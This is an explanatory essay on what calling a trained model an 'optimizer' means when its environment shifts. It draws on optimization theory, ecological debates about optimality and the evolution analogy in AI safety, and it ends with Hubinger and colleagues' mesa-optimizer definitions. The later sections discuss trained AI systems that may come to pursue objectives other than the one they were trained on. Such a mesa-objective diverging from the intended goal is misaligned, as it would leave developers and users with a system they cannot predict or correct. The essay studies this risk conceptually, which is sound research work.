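# What it means to call a trained AI system an optimizer when its environment changes

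## What do "objective", "optimum" and "optimizer" mean when a model is trained?

In mathematics, optimization means selecting the best item from a set of alternatives according to some criterion. Nearly all current AI systems are produced this way. Engineers set up an optimization problem and have computers search for a good solution, rather than writing out the rules by which a language model answers a question or a classifier sorts photographs. They call this search training. Researchers in AI safety (the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it) often call the finished system an "optimizer" too, meaning roughly that it works towards some goal of its own. They disagree about when that description fits, and the disagreement matters most when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Ecologists have argued for decades over similar language about organisms,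 partly because environments change, so there may be no fixed best design.

### The parts of an optimization problem

*Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a chapter of Stanford lecture notes, uses Smith's 1992 list of what an optimization model has to specify: the actor who chooses, the objective function the actor uses to compare options, the strategy set (the options themselves) and the constraints on what is achievable. Mathematics textbooks shorten this to "minimise $f_0(x)$ subject to $f_i(x) \leq b_i$", where $x$ is the option, $f_0$ the objective function and each $f_i$ a constraint. According to the notes, such textbooks never explain how to turn a real problem into such a formula.

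For a trained model, the parts are fairly easy to find. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) give the example of a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the program has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Engineers choose a family of formulas, nowadays usually a neural network, which has a great many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each setting of the weights gives one program. The options are therefore all the possible settings, and the actor is the engineering team, which uses training software to search them. The main constraint is the layout of the network, because no setting of the weights can produce a program outside the family.

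### From a scoring rule to an optimum

An objective starts from a scoring rule, a function that measures how bad or good one output is on one case. In machine learning, this function is usually called a loss, or a reward when higher is better. A common loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. In its main phase of training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

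People choose the scoring rule, partly for convenience. Counting mistakes is the obvious way to score a classifier, but the count jumps abruptly as the weights change. The survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) explains that this makes minimizing the count impractical at scale. Practitioners minimize a smooth function instead, and mostly find out by experiment which one works.

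The objective is the average of the scoring rule over all the cases that might come up, each weighted by how often it does:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x;w),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its right answer, $h(x;w)$ is the model's output when its weights are $w$, and $\ell$ is the scoring rule. $P$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$. Statisticians call $R$ the expected risk. The optimum is the set of weights that makes $R$ smallest, $w^* = \arg\min_w R(w)$.

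The definition of the optimum depends on $P$. If $P$ changes, $R$ becomes a different function of the weights, even if $\ell$ stays the same.

In practice nobody knows $P$, so engineers minimise the average loss over a finite set of $n$ examples. As *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes, the law of large numbers makes this sample average converge to the true average as the number of examples grows. That true average is taken over the distribution that supplied the examples, which may differ from the one the model meets in use.

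### How gradient descent searches

Hanada's picture of the search is a ball on a dark hillside. Height stands for the average loss and position for the weights. Nobody can see the valley, but the ball rolls a little way downhill, stops, and rolls again. In symbols, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\nabla R_n(w)$$

where $R_n$ is the average loss on the examples, $\nabla R_n$ is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\alpha$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly $\alpha$ times the squared length of the gradient. Large training runs use a cheaper version, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one example or a small random batch. A single step may then go uphill, but the steps tend downhill on average.

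This procedure guarantees only a local low point. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal say that finding the global optimum is intractable for deep networks. They add that practitioners often stop training early on purpose, because a network that has not fully minimised the loss on its training examples often does better on new cases. So a trained model is generally not at the optimum. Calling it optimized means that some process has improved it against an objective, which is a much weaker claim than calling it optimal.

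### Three things that people call optimizers

To an engineer training a model, an optimizer is the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. One of the best known is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps running estimates of the size and direction of recent gradients and adjusts its steps accordingly. Adam has no objective of its own and works with the gradients of whatever function the engineer supplies. Kingma and Ba also recommend it for "non-stationary objectives", meaning functions that change while the algorithm is running. An optimizer in this sense therefore need not have a fixed optimum.

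"Optimizer" can also mean the whole training process, in which the examples, the scoring rule and the update algorithm together search the space of weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this process the base optimizer. Unlike Adam alone, it has an objective.

Finally, "optimizer" can refer to the trained model, as it does in much of the writing on AI safety. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Whether a model qualifies depends on what it does when it runs, not on whether an optimization process produced it. Their example is a bottle cap. Somebody searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, so the cap has been optimized, but it does not search for or optimize anything itself. They place ordinary image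 classifiers in the same class because training has optimized them for low error, but they do not in general perform any optimization themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective once training is over. The objective shaped the weights, and the weights and the input now determine the output. If an engineer changed the scoring rule the day after training ended, the model would behave exactly as before.

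### What can change when the environment changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is later used in. Since $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the difference can be in how often each input $x$ comes up, which answer $y$ is right for a given input, or both.

Statisticians call a change in only the inputs covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. It also describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

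Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness get revised, and the name for a soft drink varies from one part of the United States to another. A model may have no means of noticing. Suppose that from tomorrow everyone called cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The photographs would look just as they did, and nothing in the inputs would reveal that every answer was now wrong. (The textbook also describes label shift, where the frequencies of the answers change, as when a disease becomes more common, while the inputs that go with each answer keep their character.)

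A small example shows what such a shift does to an objective. Suppose that a model can output only one number, $c$, whatever the input, and that the scoring rule is squared error. If the right answers have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the objective works out as

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $c$, and the other term is zero at $c = \mu$. For data with mean 2, the best prediction is therefore 2. If the mean then moves to 5, the best prediction becomes 5, and a model that still outputs 2 has an average squared error $(5-2)^2 = 9$ higher than the minimum. The scoring rule is still squared error, but the averaged objective is a different function because its formula now contains 5 instead of 2, and its optimum has moved.

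So "the objective is fixed" can mean several things, because the scoring rule, the averaged objective and the optimum don't always change together. If the data keep their mean of 2 but spread out more widely, the averaged objective changes (every prediction has a larger average squared error) while the optimum stays at 2. The scoring rule can also change while the data stay the same. If the answers 0, 0 and 6 are equally likely, the best constant prediction is their mean, 2, under squared error, but their median, 0, under absolute error, which does not square the difference. The theory of distribution shift deals with changes in $P$, and *General Machine Learning* (2026) argues for a broader theory in which the evaluator may change as well.

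Whether the optimum moves when the data changes also depends on which models are allowed. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A, for which the right answer is always 0, and B, for which it is always 10. If a model must give the same answer to every input, the answer that minimizes squared error is the mean, which is 2 when 80% of cases are A and 5 when the split is even. A model that can answer 0 for A and 10 for B is optimal under both splits. The change in the split is purely covariate shift, because the right answer for each kind of input stays the same.

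### Frozen models and in-context learning

The prediction stuck at 2 is a simple example of a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. Most of the textbook theory of machine learning is about this case, in which a model is trained once and then deployed on data from the same distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives two hypothetical examples, a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door and never updates, and a shop's recommendation system that keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. The Stanford notes state the general point: "When we optimize, we are adapting to the past."

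Had training continued, the prediction would have moved. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the new objective takes it from 2 to 2.6, then to about 3.1, and after ten steps to about 4.7. Engineers do much the same when the world drifts slowly, running a few more update steps on fresh data instead of starting again. (An optimum that never stops moving raises further difficulties.)

But frozen weights do not mean frozen behaviour. Large language models can pick up a task from examples in the text that a user gives them, called the prompt or context, and researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines it as follows. A predictor $T_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ receives a context $C_n$ of $n$ worked examples and a new query $x_\star$, and outputs

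$$\hat{y}_\star = T_\theta(C_n, x_\star)$$

without any change to $\theta$. What changes is the network's internal activity as it processes the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training, which does alter the weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops, an idea that it traces to the paper introducing the language model GPT-3. In the outer loop, gradient-based training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. The inner loop runs when somebody uses the model, and there the examples in the prompt do the adjusting.

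An "optimizer" can also be an AI agent. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), one agent attempts tasks with its weights frozen, while an "optimizer agent" reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the context to correct the first agent's errors. This rewriting replaces the weight update in ordinary training.

An in-context version of the moving mean replaces the constant 2 with a program that outputs the average of the examples in its input. The program never changes, but it outputs about 2 when given $n$ independent examples from the old data and about 5 when given $n$ from the new data, with an expected squared error only $\sigma^2/n$ above the minimum. The average of a set of numbers is also the constant that minimises squared error on them, so the program solves a small optimization problem every time it runs, although it compares no alternatives and its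 code need not mention squared error. The constant model still outputs 2, which was the optimum for the old data but is not for the new data. Before we can say whether either is an optimizer, we have to decide which of the scoring rule, the averaged objective, the location of the optimum and the weights must stay fixed for the word to make sense.

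## Why do ecologists object to calling organisms optimal?

Biologists often use the mathematics of optimization to explain an organism's traits. An optimality model predicts a trait by calculating which available variant does best on a stated measure, such as food gathered per minute. Critics have attacked these models since at least the 1970s. Much of the argument is about what the modeller has to hold fixed to get an answer: the measure, the environment, or the other organisms in it.

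### How an optimality model works

*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik, 2008) describes how optimality models are generally built. The modeller lists the values a trait could take and writes down a fitness function, which gives the success of each value in the present environment. Fitness usually means the number of offspring an organism leaves, or a proxy for that number. The model then predicts which value selection would make most common if the population had enough time in the current environment to settle. It leaves out the genes behind the trait.

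Take a bird that feeds on insects in bushes. Suppose that in $t$ minutes it finds a fraction $1-e^{-t/10}$ of the insects in a bush, so that each further minute yields less, and that it then needs $\tau$ minutes to fly to the next bush. Its average intake, in bushfuls per minute, is

$$\frac{1-e^{-t/10}}{\tau+t}$$

With bushes ten minutes apart, the bird gets 0.026 bushfuls a minute if it leaves each bush after 5 minutes and 0.029 if it leaves after 20. It gets the most, 0.032, by leaving after about 11.5 minutes. At that point, the rate at which it finds insects in the bush has dropped to its average for the whole trip, including the flight. Ecologists call the rule of leaving at this point the marginal value theorem.

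If the bushes were thirty minutes apart, the best stay would be about 17.5 minutes. A bird that still left after 11.5 minutes would collect about 5% less food than it could. The optimum changes with the distance between bushes, even though the measure (food per minute) stays the same.

*Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, by Charnov and Parker, applies the model beyond food to dung flies, where the "patch" is a female and the male has to decide how long to stay with her. Larger males transfer sperm faster and copulate for less time. The rate multiplied by the duration is about 2.2 for males of any size, so the last male to mate fertilises about $1-e^{-2.2}$, or 89%, of the eggs. Charnov and Parker use optimality models to work out when selection would favour such a constant.

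### Selection is not the only cause of a trait

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called adaptationism. Potochnik describes this, roughly, as the view that selection is the only important influence on evolution, so that traits typically reach their optimal values. Gould and Lewontin listed other influences. The few individuals that start a new population may happen to carry unusual genes. A worse variant of a gene can spread through a whole population by chance, and a better one can disappear while it is still rare.

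An optimality model contains none of this. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, explain that modelers usually look only at traits because they believe selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on a trait that matters. If that belief is false, the bird may leave the bush at the wrong time for reasons the model cannot represent.

The best defence of the models is Potochnik's distinction between strong and weak uses of them, because Gould and Lewontin's objection threatens only the strong use. In the strong use, a biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on the trait, so even a small mismatch with observation counts against it. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model accurately represents the part that selection played. Other influences may have pushed the trait away from the predicted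 value, within limits.

Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use. As evidence, she notes that they check whether the trait is heritable, whether the fitness function is right and whether the environment has been constant, but put little effort into showing that the trait is at the optimum. Before much is known, some use the models in a still weaker way, to explore how selection might have worked.

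Even the weak use depends on comparing the right options. Kangaroos travel by leaping, and even if running on two legs would serve them better, they would be very unlikely to evolve it, because the first changes from leaping towards running would make them move less well. A model that compared leaping with running might describe the advantages correctly and still be nearly useless, so modellers look for local optima, the best among the variants that the population can reach.

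This defence justifies the models as accounts of what selection does, but it leaves open whether any organism is optimal. A biologist who makes only the weak claim therefore has no grounds for calling the bird an optimal forager.

### Whether organisms have a problem to solve

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, go further than Gould and Lewontin. They argue that an optimum is the best solution to a problem, and that evolution has no problem to solve. In their example, the organ that became the vertebrate eye must have helped its owners to survive or breed at every stage of its history, but how it helped kept changing along with its structure. No stage was selected for its usefulness to a later one, although a biologist looking back may see a long search for a good camera.

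They add that this would happen even in a constant environment. What selection favours depends on the animals present as well as on their surroundings, so it changes as the animals evolve. Where the environment does change, a population may spend more time following a moving optimum than at it.

Their other main complaint is that nobody can identify the measure independently of the animal's behaviour. Foraging theory assumes that selection can improve feeding separately from other activities. But a bird that watches for hawks eats more slowly. Either feeding and avoiding predators are not independent, and there is no reason to expect the bird to maximise its intake, or the real activity was "feeding while avoiding predators" all along. Pierce and Ollason say that biologists choose between these interpretations after seeing what the animal does, and that with enough of this freedom they can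 always find some function on which the observed behaviour is optimal.

Cowie (1977) tested the marginal value theorem on great tits and found that they stayed in each patch longer than it predicted. He had assumed that the difference in energy use between searching and travelling was negligible. When he accounted for it, the discrepancy was no longer significant, and he concluded that the tits foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason object that he should have measured the energy use experimentally before accepting the fit.

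Stearns and Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of the journal. They say that "fitness" has a precise technical meaning within any model, even if people use the word loosely in conversation, and that every science rests on some circular axioms. They also accuse Pierce and Ollason of attacking a straw man, saying that modellers have a more sophisticated view of constraints than the critics allow. But they agree with some points near the end of the list, including certain problems in analysing foraging behaviour.

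The objection about Cowie's tits seems methodologically right to me, but it is a reason to take a further measurement, not to abandon the theory.

### Satisficing, and an experiment with ants

Animals may do well enough rather than as well as possible. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for accepting the first option that meets some minimum standard. In 1992, Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory, based partly on an ant experiment by Nonacs and Dill.

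Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, disagreed with Ward's reading of their ant experiment. They had fed colonies of *Lasius pallitarsis* liquid diets of five strengths, the weakest diluted sixteen times. Colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly faster than those on the half-strength one, and Ward inferred that the ants had no need to prefer either. But Nonacs and Dill point out that the colonies consistently preferred the stronger food when two feeding sites differed only in food strength, and preferred the safer site when the two differed only in danger.

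In the main test, the richer food was at the more dangerous site. A colony that maximised energy would always choose the rich site, and one that minimised deaths would always choose the safe one. Nonacs and Dill expected a compromise that maximised colony growth, meaning new brood minus dead adults. The difference in expected growth between the sites accounted for about 82% of the variation in how the ants divided their time, while the difference in calories was not a significant predictor. The ants used both sites equally when the extra growth from the rich food roughly made up for the foragers lost in getting it.

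Ward could still say that the ants were satisficing by some standard, and Nonacs and Dill object to the idea for this reason. Unless somebody states the minimum requirement in advance, any living animal has met it. Ward also suggested that animals short of time or information use rules of thumb. Nonacs and Dill answer that a quick rule may be the best choice available to an animal that has to decide within a second, which would make the rule the solution to an optimization problem with a time limit.

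They concede, though, that nobody has ever tested whether an animal is optimal over everything it does, and they think nobody should try. A perfectly adapted organism leaves the most offspring possible by definition. Borrowing a phrase from Stearns and Schmid-Hempel, they call this a "deep axiom", a tautology that keeps the theory consistent. Biologists can test a narrower model with a stated measure, like the three that made different predictions about the ants. The experiment supports colony growth over energy or safety as a description of the ants' choices, but it cannot show that the colonies were doing as well as any ants could.

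### Whether selection maximises fitness

Optimality modellers usually assume that selection pushes organisms towards greater fitness. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that any general result of this kind is true. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* distinguishes several claims that people treat as one.

One claim is that a population stops evolving exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum. Another is that selection reliably raises average fitness, even if the population never reaches a maximum. Both hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is, but they fail in general. In 1964 Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any maximum. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations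 of their parents' genes, and a gene that helps a parent may do harm when combined with the child's other genes. Average fitness can fall in such models even without chance or harmful mutations, when selection is the only thing changing the gene frequencies.

A third claim is that, at a stable equilibrium, every organism has the trait that maximises its own fitness among the feasible options. Sickle-cell anaemia looks like a clear counterexample. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies develop the disease. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.8 and those with two 0.2. The population reaches equilibrium when the sickle-cell version makes up a fifth of all copies of the gene. With random mating, 64% of children then have no sickle-cell copy, 32% have one and 4% have two. Only about a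 third therefore have the fittest combination, although average fitness, at 0.84, is as high as random mating allows.

Hammerstein answers such cases with his "streetcar theory". A population may stay for a while at an equilibrium that depends on its genetic details, like a streetcar at a temporary stop. New mutations may eventually overcome these genetic constraints, and the population then moves on. Hammerstein argues that the last stop will be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which every organism makes its best response to what the others do. On this view, individuals do maximise fitness in a real sense, but the population may take a very long time to reach that state.

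Birch also considers a newer reading of R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". On this reading, the theorem is exactly true but describes only part of the change in average fitness. He then examines Alan Grafen's work connecting gene frequencies to optimal choice, and concludes that neither establishes a biologically meaningful principle of maximisation. He advises biologists to stop looking for a universal principle and instead find principles that hold under stated conditions, then show that the evolution of a particular trait met those conditions.

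### What a fluctuating environment does to the optimum

James Holland Jones writes in *Efficiency Is the Enemy* that optimizing means adapting to the past. He is referring to nonstationary change, in which the statistical pattern of a process itself shifts over time. His notes also quote the economist Brian Arthur, who says that where a problem is ill-defined, optimizing behaviour is ill-defined too. For an organism, this would mean that it makes no sense to talk about the best design in a world that keeps changing.

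A stationary environment can still vary a great deal. For example, half the years might be wet and half dry. Type A plants leave 4 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while type B plants leave 1.2 in either. Type A has the higher arithmetic mean, $(4+0.2)/2=2.1$ against 1.2, so a modeller who averaged over years would pick it.

A lineage grows by multiplication, because each year's offspring are the parents of the next year's, so that average is the wrong measure. Over one wet and one dry year, A multiplies by $4\times0.2=0.8$ and B by $1.2\times1.2=1.44$. The growth per year is the geometric mean, which is the square root of each product, or about 0.89 for A and 1.2 for B. After five wet and five dry years, 1,000 plants of type A have become about 330, while 1,000 of type B have become about 6,200.

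If each year is an independent coin toss, type A has a much larger expected population than type B after ten years. But that expectation depends on rare runs of wet years in which A multiplies enormously. A has about a 38% chance of being ahead of B after ten years and about a 3% chance after a hundred.

Now let $p$ be the share of wet years. Type A prevails in the long run if

$$p\ln 4+(1-p)\ln 0.2>\ln 1.2$$

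which gives $p>\ln 6/\ln 20\approx0.60$. So there is a best type when half the years are wet and a different best type when 70% are, and the weather may change every year in either climate. What has to stay fixed for the optimum to stay put is (roughly) the share of wet years. Jones's remark applies when that share drifts. If the climate became wetter, a population made up of type B would be adapted to the drier past.

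The answer also depends on which types are available. A plant that could sense the coming season and leave 4 offspring in wet years and 1.2 in dry ones would beat both types in any climate that has both kinds of year. It might not beat them if growing the sensor reduced its number of offspring enough.

### When the best type depends on the others

A population can change its own environment, and when it does, there may be no optimum even if external conditions such as the weather stay constant.

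Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example. Suppose each type's growth rate is the share of the population that it beats minus the share that beats it. If 60% of the population are scissors and 20% each are rock and paper, rock grows at $0.6-0.2=0.4$, scissors at 0 and paper at $-0.4$. Once rock is common, paper grows, then scissors, then rock again. With a third of each, every type's growth rate is zero, so the population is at equilibrium, but no type is better than the others. Selection is called frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. Potochnik counts game-theoretic models of this sort as optimality models in a broad sense, and notes that some of them predict an endless cycle.

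Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, give an exact condition for when selection does have something to maximise. They write fitness as $\rho(X,E)$, where $X$ is a strategy, or type, and $E$ is the environment, including everything living or non-living outside the individual that affects it. A positive $\rho$ means that the type increases and a negative one that it declines. The types already present shape $E$, for instance by eating the food. An optimization principle exists if and only if there are functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ such that

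$$\operatorname{sign}[\rho(X,E)]=\operatorname{sign}[\psi(X)+\phi(E)]$$

Here $\psi$ gives each type a single score, and the environment only sets the pass mark, $-\phi(E)$. A harsh environment raises the pass mark for every type but cannot change their ranking.

To see why this is enough, suppose the resident type $X_r$ has a steady population, so $\psi(X_r)+\phi(E)=0$. A rare mutant $X$ in the same environment increases only if $\psi(X)+\phi(E)>0$, which means $\psi(X)>\psi(X_r)$. Selection therefore raises $\psi$ each time a mutant replaces the resident.

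Rock, paper, scissors cannot meet the condition. Paper invades a population of rock, so it needs a higher score than rock. For the same reason, scissors needs a higher score than paper and rock needs a higher score than scissors, but no three numbers can satisfy all three requirements.

The example of wet and dry years can meet this condition if crowding cuts every type's offspring by the same factor $k$. A type's long-run growth is then $p\ln w_{\text{wet}}+(1-p)\ln w_{\text{dry}}+\ln k$, where the $w$'s are its offspring in each kind of year. The first two terms are $\psi$ and the last is $\phi$. This works only while $p$ is fixed. The ranking of A and B reverses when $p$ is about 60%, so no single score works for both a dry climate and a wet one.

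Metz and colleagues conclude that pure optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, illustrate this with a standard model of competition. A population grows at rate $r$ when it is small, and competition of strength $\alpha$ holds it at a size of $r/\alpha$. If a trait affects only $r$, evolution maximises both the growth rate and the population size. If the trait also affects $\alpha$, evolution still maximises the population size but no longer the growth rate. If the strength of competition depends on the traits of both competitors, as when tall plants shade short ones, evolution in general maximises neither. Rohr and Loeuille think that optimization arguments fail for most real traits.

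They also note that it follows from the Metz condition that evolution cannot maintain several types side by side where an optimization principle holds. If all types could be ranked on a single scale, the highest one would replace the others. Diversity maintained by selection is therefore evidence against a single scale.

### How the argument reached AI safety

Writers on AI safety have used evolution to warn that an AI trained for one thing may end up pursuing another. They argue that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and its help to others who carry the same genes, yet humans use contraception, so they are not trying to maximise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is one well-known source of this argument.

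In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala (2023) calls the premise about evolution misleading shorthand. Selection favoured pale peppered moths in England until soot darkened the cities, then dark ones, then pale ones again when the air cleared. "Fitness" describes what was selected for in all three periods, but the favoured colour changed twice. Bacteria go through a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills unprotected neighbours. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote do better. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither do better, which leaves the population open to attack again.

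Selection can also make a population worse off on average. Sotala borrows a textbook's example of bushes that evolve trunks. The first trees shade their neighbours and take their water. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, spend energy on wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Sotala then imagines breeding moths for paleness. Out of 100 moths, he lets all the pale ones breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. The pale variant of the gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of the copies, and the calculation gives it a fitness of 45, against 32.5 for the dark one. He says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimizing for fitness, because the breeder wanted pale moths and the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured them. Unlike evolution, an engineer who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion constant,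 so Sotala expects the AI to stick to what it was selected for more reliably than the usual argument suggests.

He also disputes the contraception example. Foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide. One study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded it after 54 of 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer than farmers, who can use them as workers. On this account, humans have always weighed children against other things and still do in modern conditions.

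The commenter leogao, replying under the post (also titled *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*), accepts most of the biology but rejects the conclusion. He argues that changing selection makes evolution unlike training on a fixed set of labelled pictures, but much like reinforcement learning (training by reward), especially with several agents. Early in its training, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might earn rewards with a tactic that works against weak opponents, but the tactic stops earning them as the opponents learn to defend against it. For the moths, he says, cause and effect run the opposite way from the breeder's case. The breeder chooses a colour and arranges for it to survive, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to what selection optimizes than any particular colour is.

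Sotala answered that AlphaGo was still being rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing. I think this compares the wrong things, because making the toxin corresponds to a tactic in Go, and leaving descendants corresponds to a win. Descendants count throughout the cycle, just as wins do, so in both cases the scoring rule stays the same while the averaged objective changes with the opponents.

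Before this exchange, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had argued more generally, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, that when several agents train together, solving one social task often creates new ones. They call the resulting series of challenges, which arises from the agents' own competition and cooperation, an "autocurriculum". Solutions that used to work can then stop working, even if the rules stay the same and the engineers don't intervene.

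The two processes still differ, because somebody wrote the rule for winning at Go into the program before it played a game, while nobody specified reproduction as a goal for bacteria. Engineers can make the comparison literal by using inclusive fitness as the training signal. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) give each artificial agent a genotype and calculate its reward from the success of agents that share its genes.

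Another commenter argued that selecting for fitness in changing climates amounts to selecting for a conditional rule, such as growing long fur if it is cold and short fur otherwise. Some animals do have such rules. In principle, all of inclusive fitness could be written as one enormous conditional rule, but no animal could sustain a brain capable of following it. Evolution therefore produced simpler drives that worked in the conditions of the time. The commenter expects reinforcement learning to do the same, finding whatever simple rule matches human values on the training data. This is a good answer to Sotala's optimism because it applies even when the selection criterion never changes.

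Sotala later separated a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He accepts the weak version, that in new circumstances a drive may have effects very different from those it was selected for. He rejects the strong version, that evolution gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal almost beyond recognition. According to leogao, the weak version is enough to support the worry about AI. An abstract drive can produce quite new actions without itself changing. People have always feared death and disease, for example, but those fears led them to eradicate smallpox only recently.

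In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives a different reason to distrust the analogy. An animal learns a huge amount during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and selection then slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. In gradient descent, each update alters the same weights that hold what the model has learned so far. How much we can learn about AI from evolution therefore depends on more than whether evolution's target moves. Whether evolution counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition is a further question.

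### Which objections apply to trained models

Pierce and Ollason's complaint that biologists invent the measure afterwards does not apply to the training of a model, because engineers write the loss down before training and anyone with the data can compute it. The complaint does apply when someone infers a goal from a finished model's behaviour, since many goals will fit the same behaviour. Researchers could follow Nonacs and Dill's work on ants by stating several candidate objectives in advance, then putting the system in a situation where those objectives would lead to different choices.

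An objection similar to Gould and Lewontin's applies to trained networks, because a network's behaviour depends not only on the loss but also on its architecture, its starting weights, the order of the training examples and when the engineers stopped training. Potochnik's distinction also applies, since the loss may explain much of a model's behaviour without the model being at an optimum.

The objections from genetics mostly do not apply to gradient descent. It improves one set of weights without shuffling them with another set at each step, so it has no counterpart to Moran's problem. Small enough steps along the full gradient are also guaranteed to reduce the loss, whereas population geneticists cannot guarantee that selection will raise average fitness.

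The example of wet and dry years does apply to trained models, in two ways. First, a frozen model stays fitted to the mix of conditions it was trained on, like plants of type B after the climate turns wet. Second, the usual training objective is an arithmetic mean. An engineer who trained a model to maximise average offspring per year would get type A, the one that dies out. Where one disaster can wipe out all earlier gains, a system's average score over separate cases is a poor guide to its long-run performance, unless the scoring rule accounts for such disasters, for example by using the logarithm of the offspring.

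Frequency dependence arises when agents train against one another. It does not arise when a model learns from a fixed archive, because the data don't change in response to the model, but it can begin after deployment. A spam filter trained on last year's messages has an optimum for those messages. Once spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, the best filter and the best spam depend on each other, and there may be no filter that stays best for long.

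## What is a mesa-optimizer, and what does the definition exclude?

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained spam filter could in principle classify each message through such a search, but one that only applies the same fixed rules to every message is not an optimizer under this definition.

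Evan Hubinger later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and that the paper had defined it in a "very mechanistic" way. He contrasted this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps predict its behaviour.

### The definition clause by clause

"Internally searching" refers to the algorithm a system runs, so two systems can give the same output for every input even though only one of them is an optimizer. For example, a satnav that compares routes and picks the fastest is an optimizer. A driver would get the same directions from a printed table listing the satnav's route for every pair of addresses, but the table is not an optimizer because it does not search.

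The search space can consist of outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules for choosing actions). Gradient descent meets the definition, and its search space is the possible settings of the weights. A mesa-optimizer would usually search through things it could do. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In that case, the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it.

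"Explicitly represented" is the vaguest part of the definition. Something in the system has to score the candidates. In a satnav, a programmer could point to the line of code that adds up the minutes, but in a neural network a single calculation may involve millions of weights, and it is unclear what would count as explicit. Hubinger and colleagues admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer". They add that this and the difficulty of looking inside networks make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

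### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

The base objective, such as the average loss, is the criterion the training process uses to choose between models. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own possible outputs. Engineers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective results from training and could be any objective that leads to good scores.

The behavioural objective is the one that a system appears to serve, judging by what it does. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that watch behaviour and infer a reward function to explain it.)

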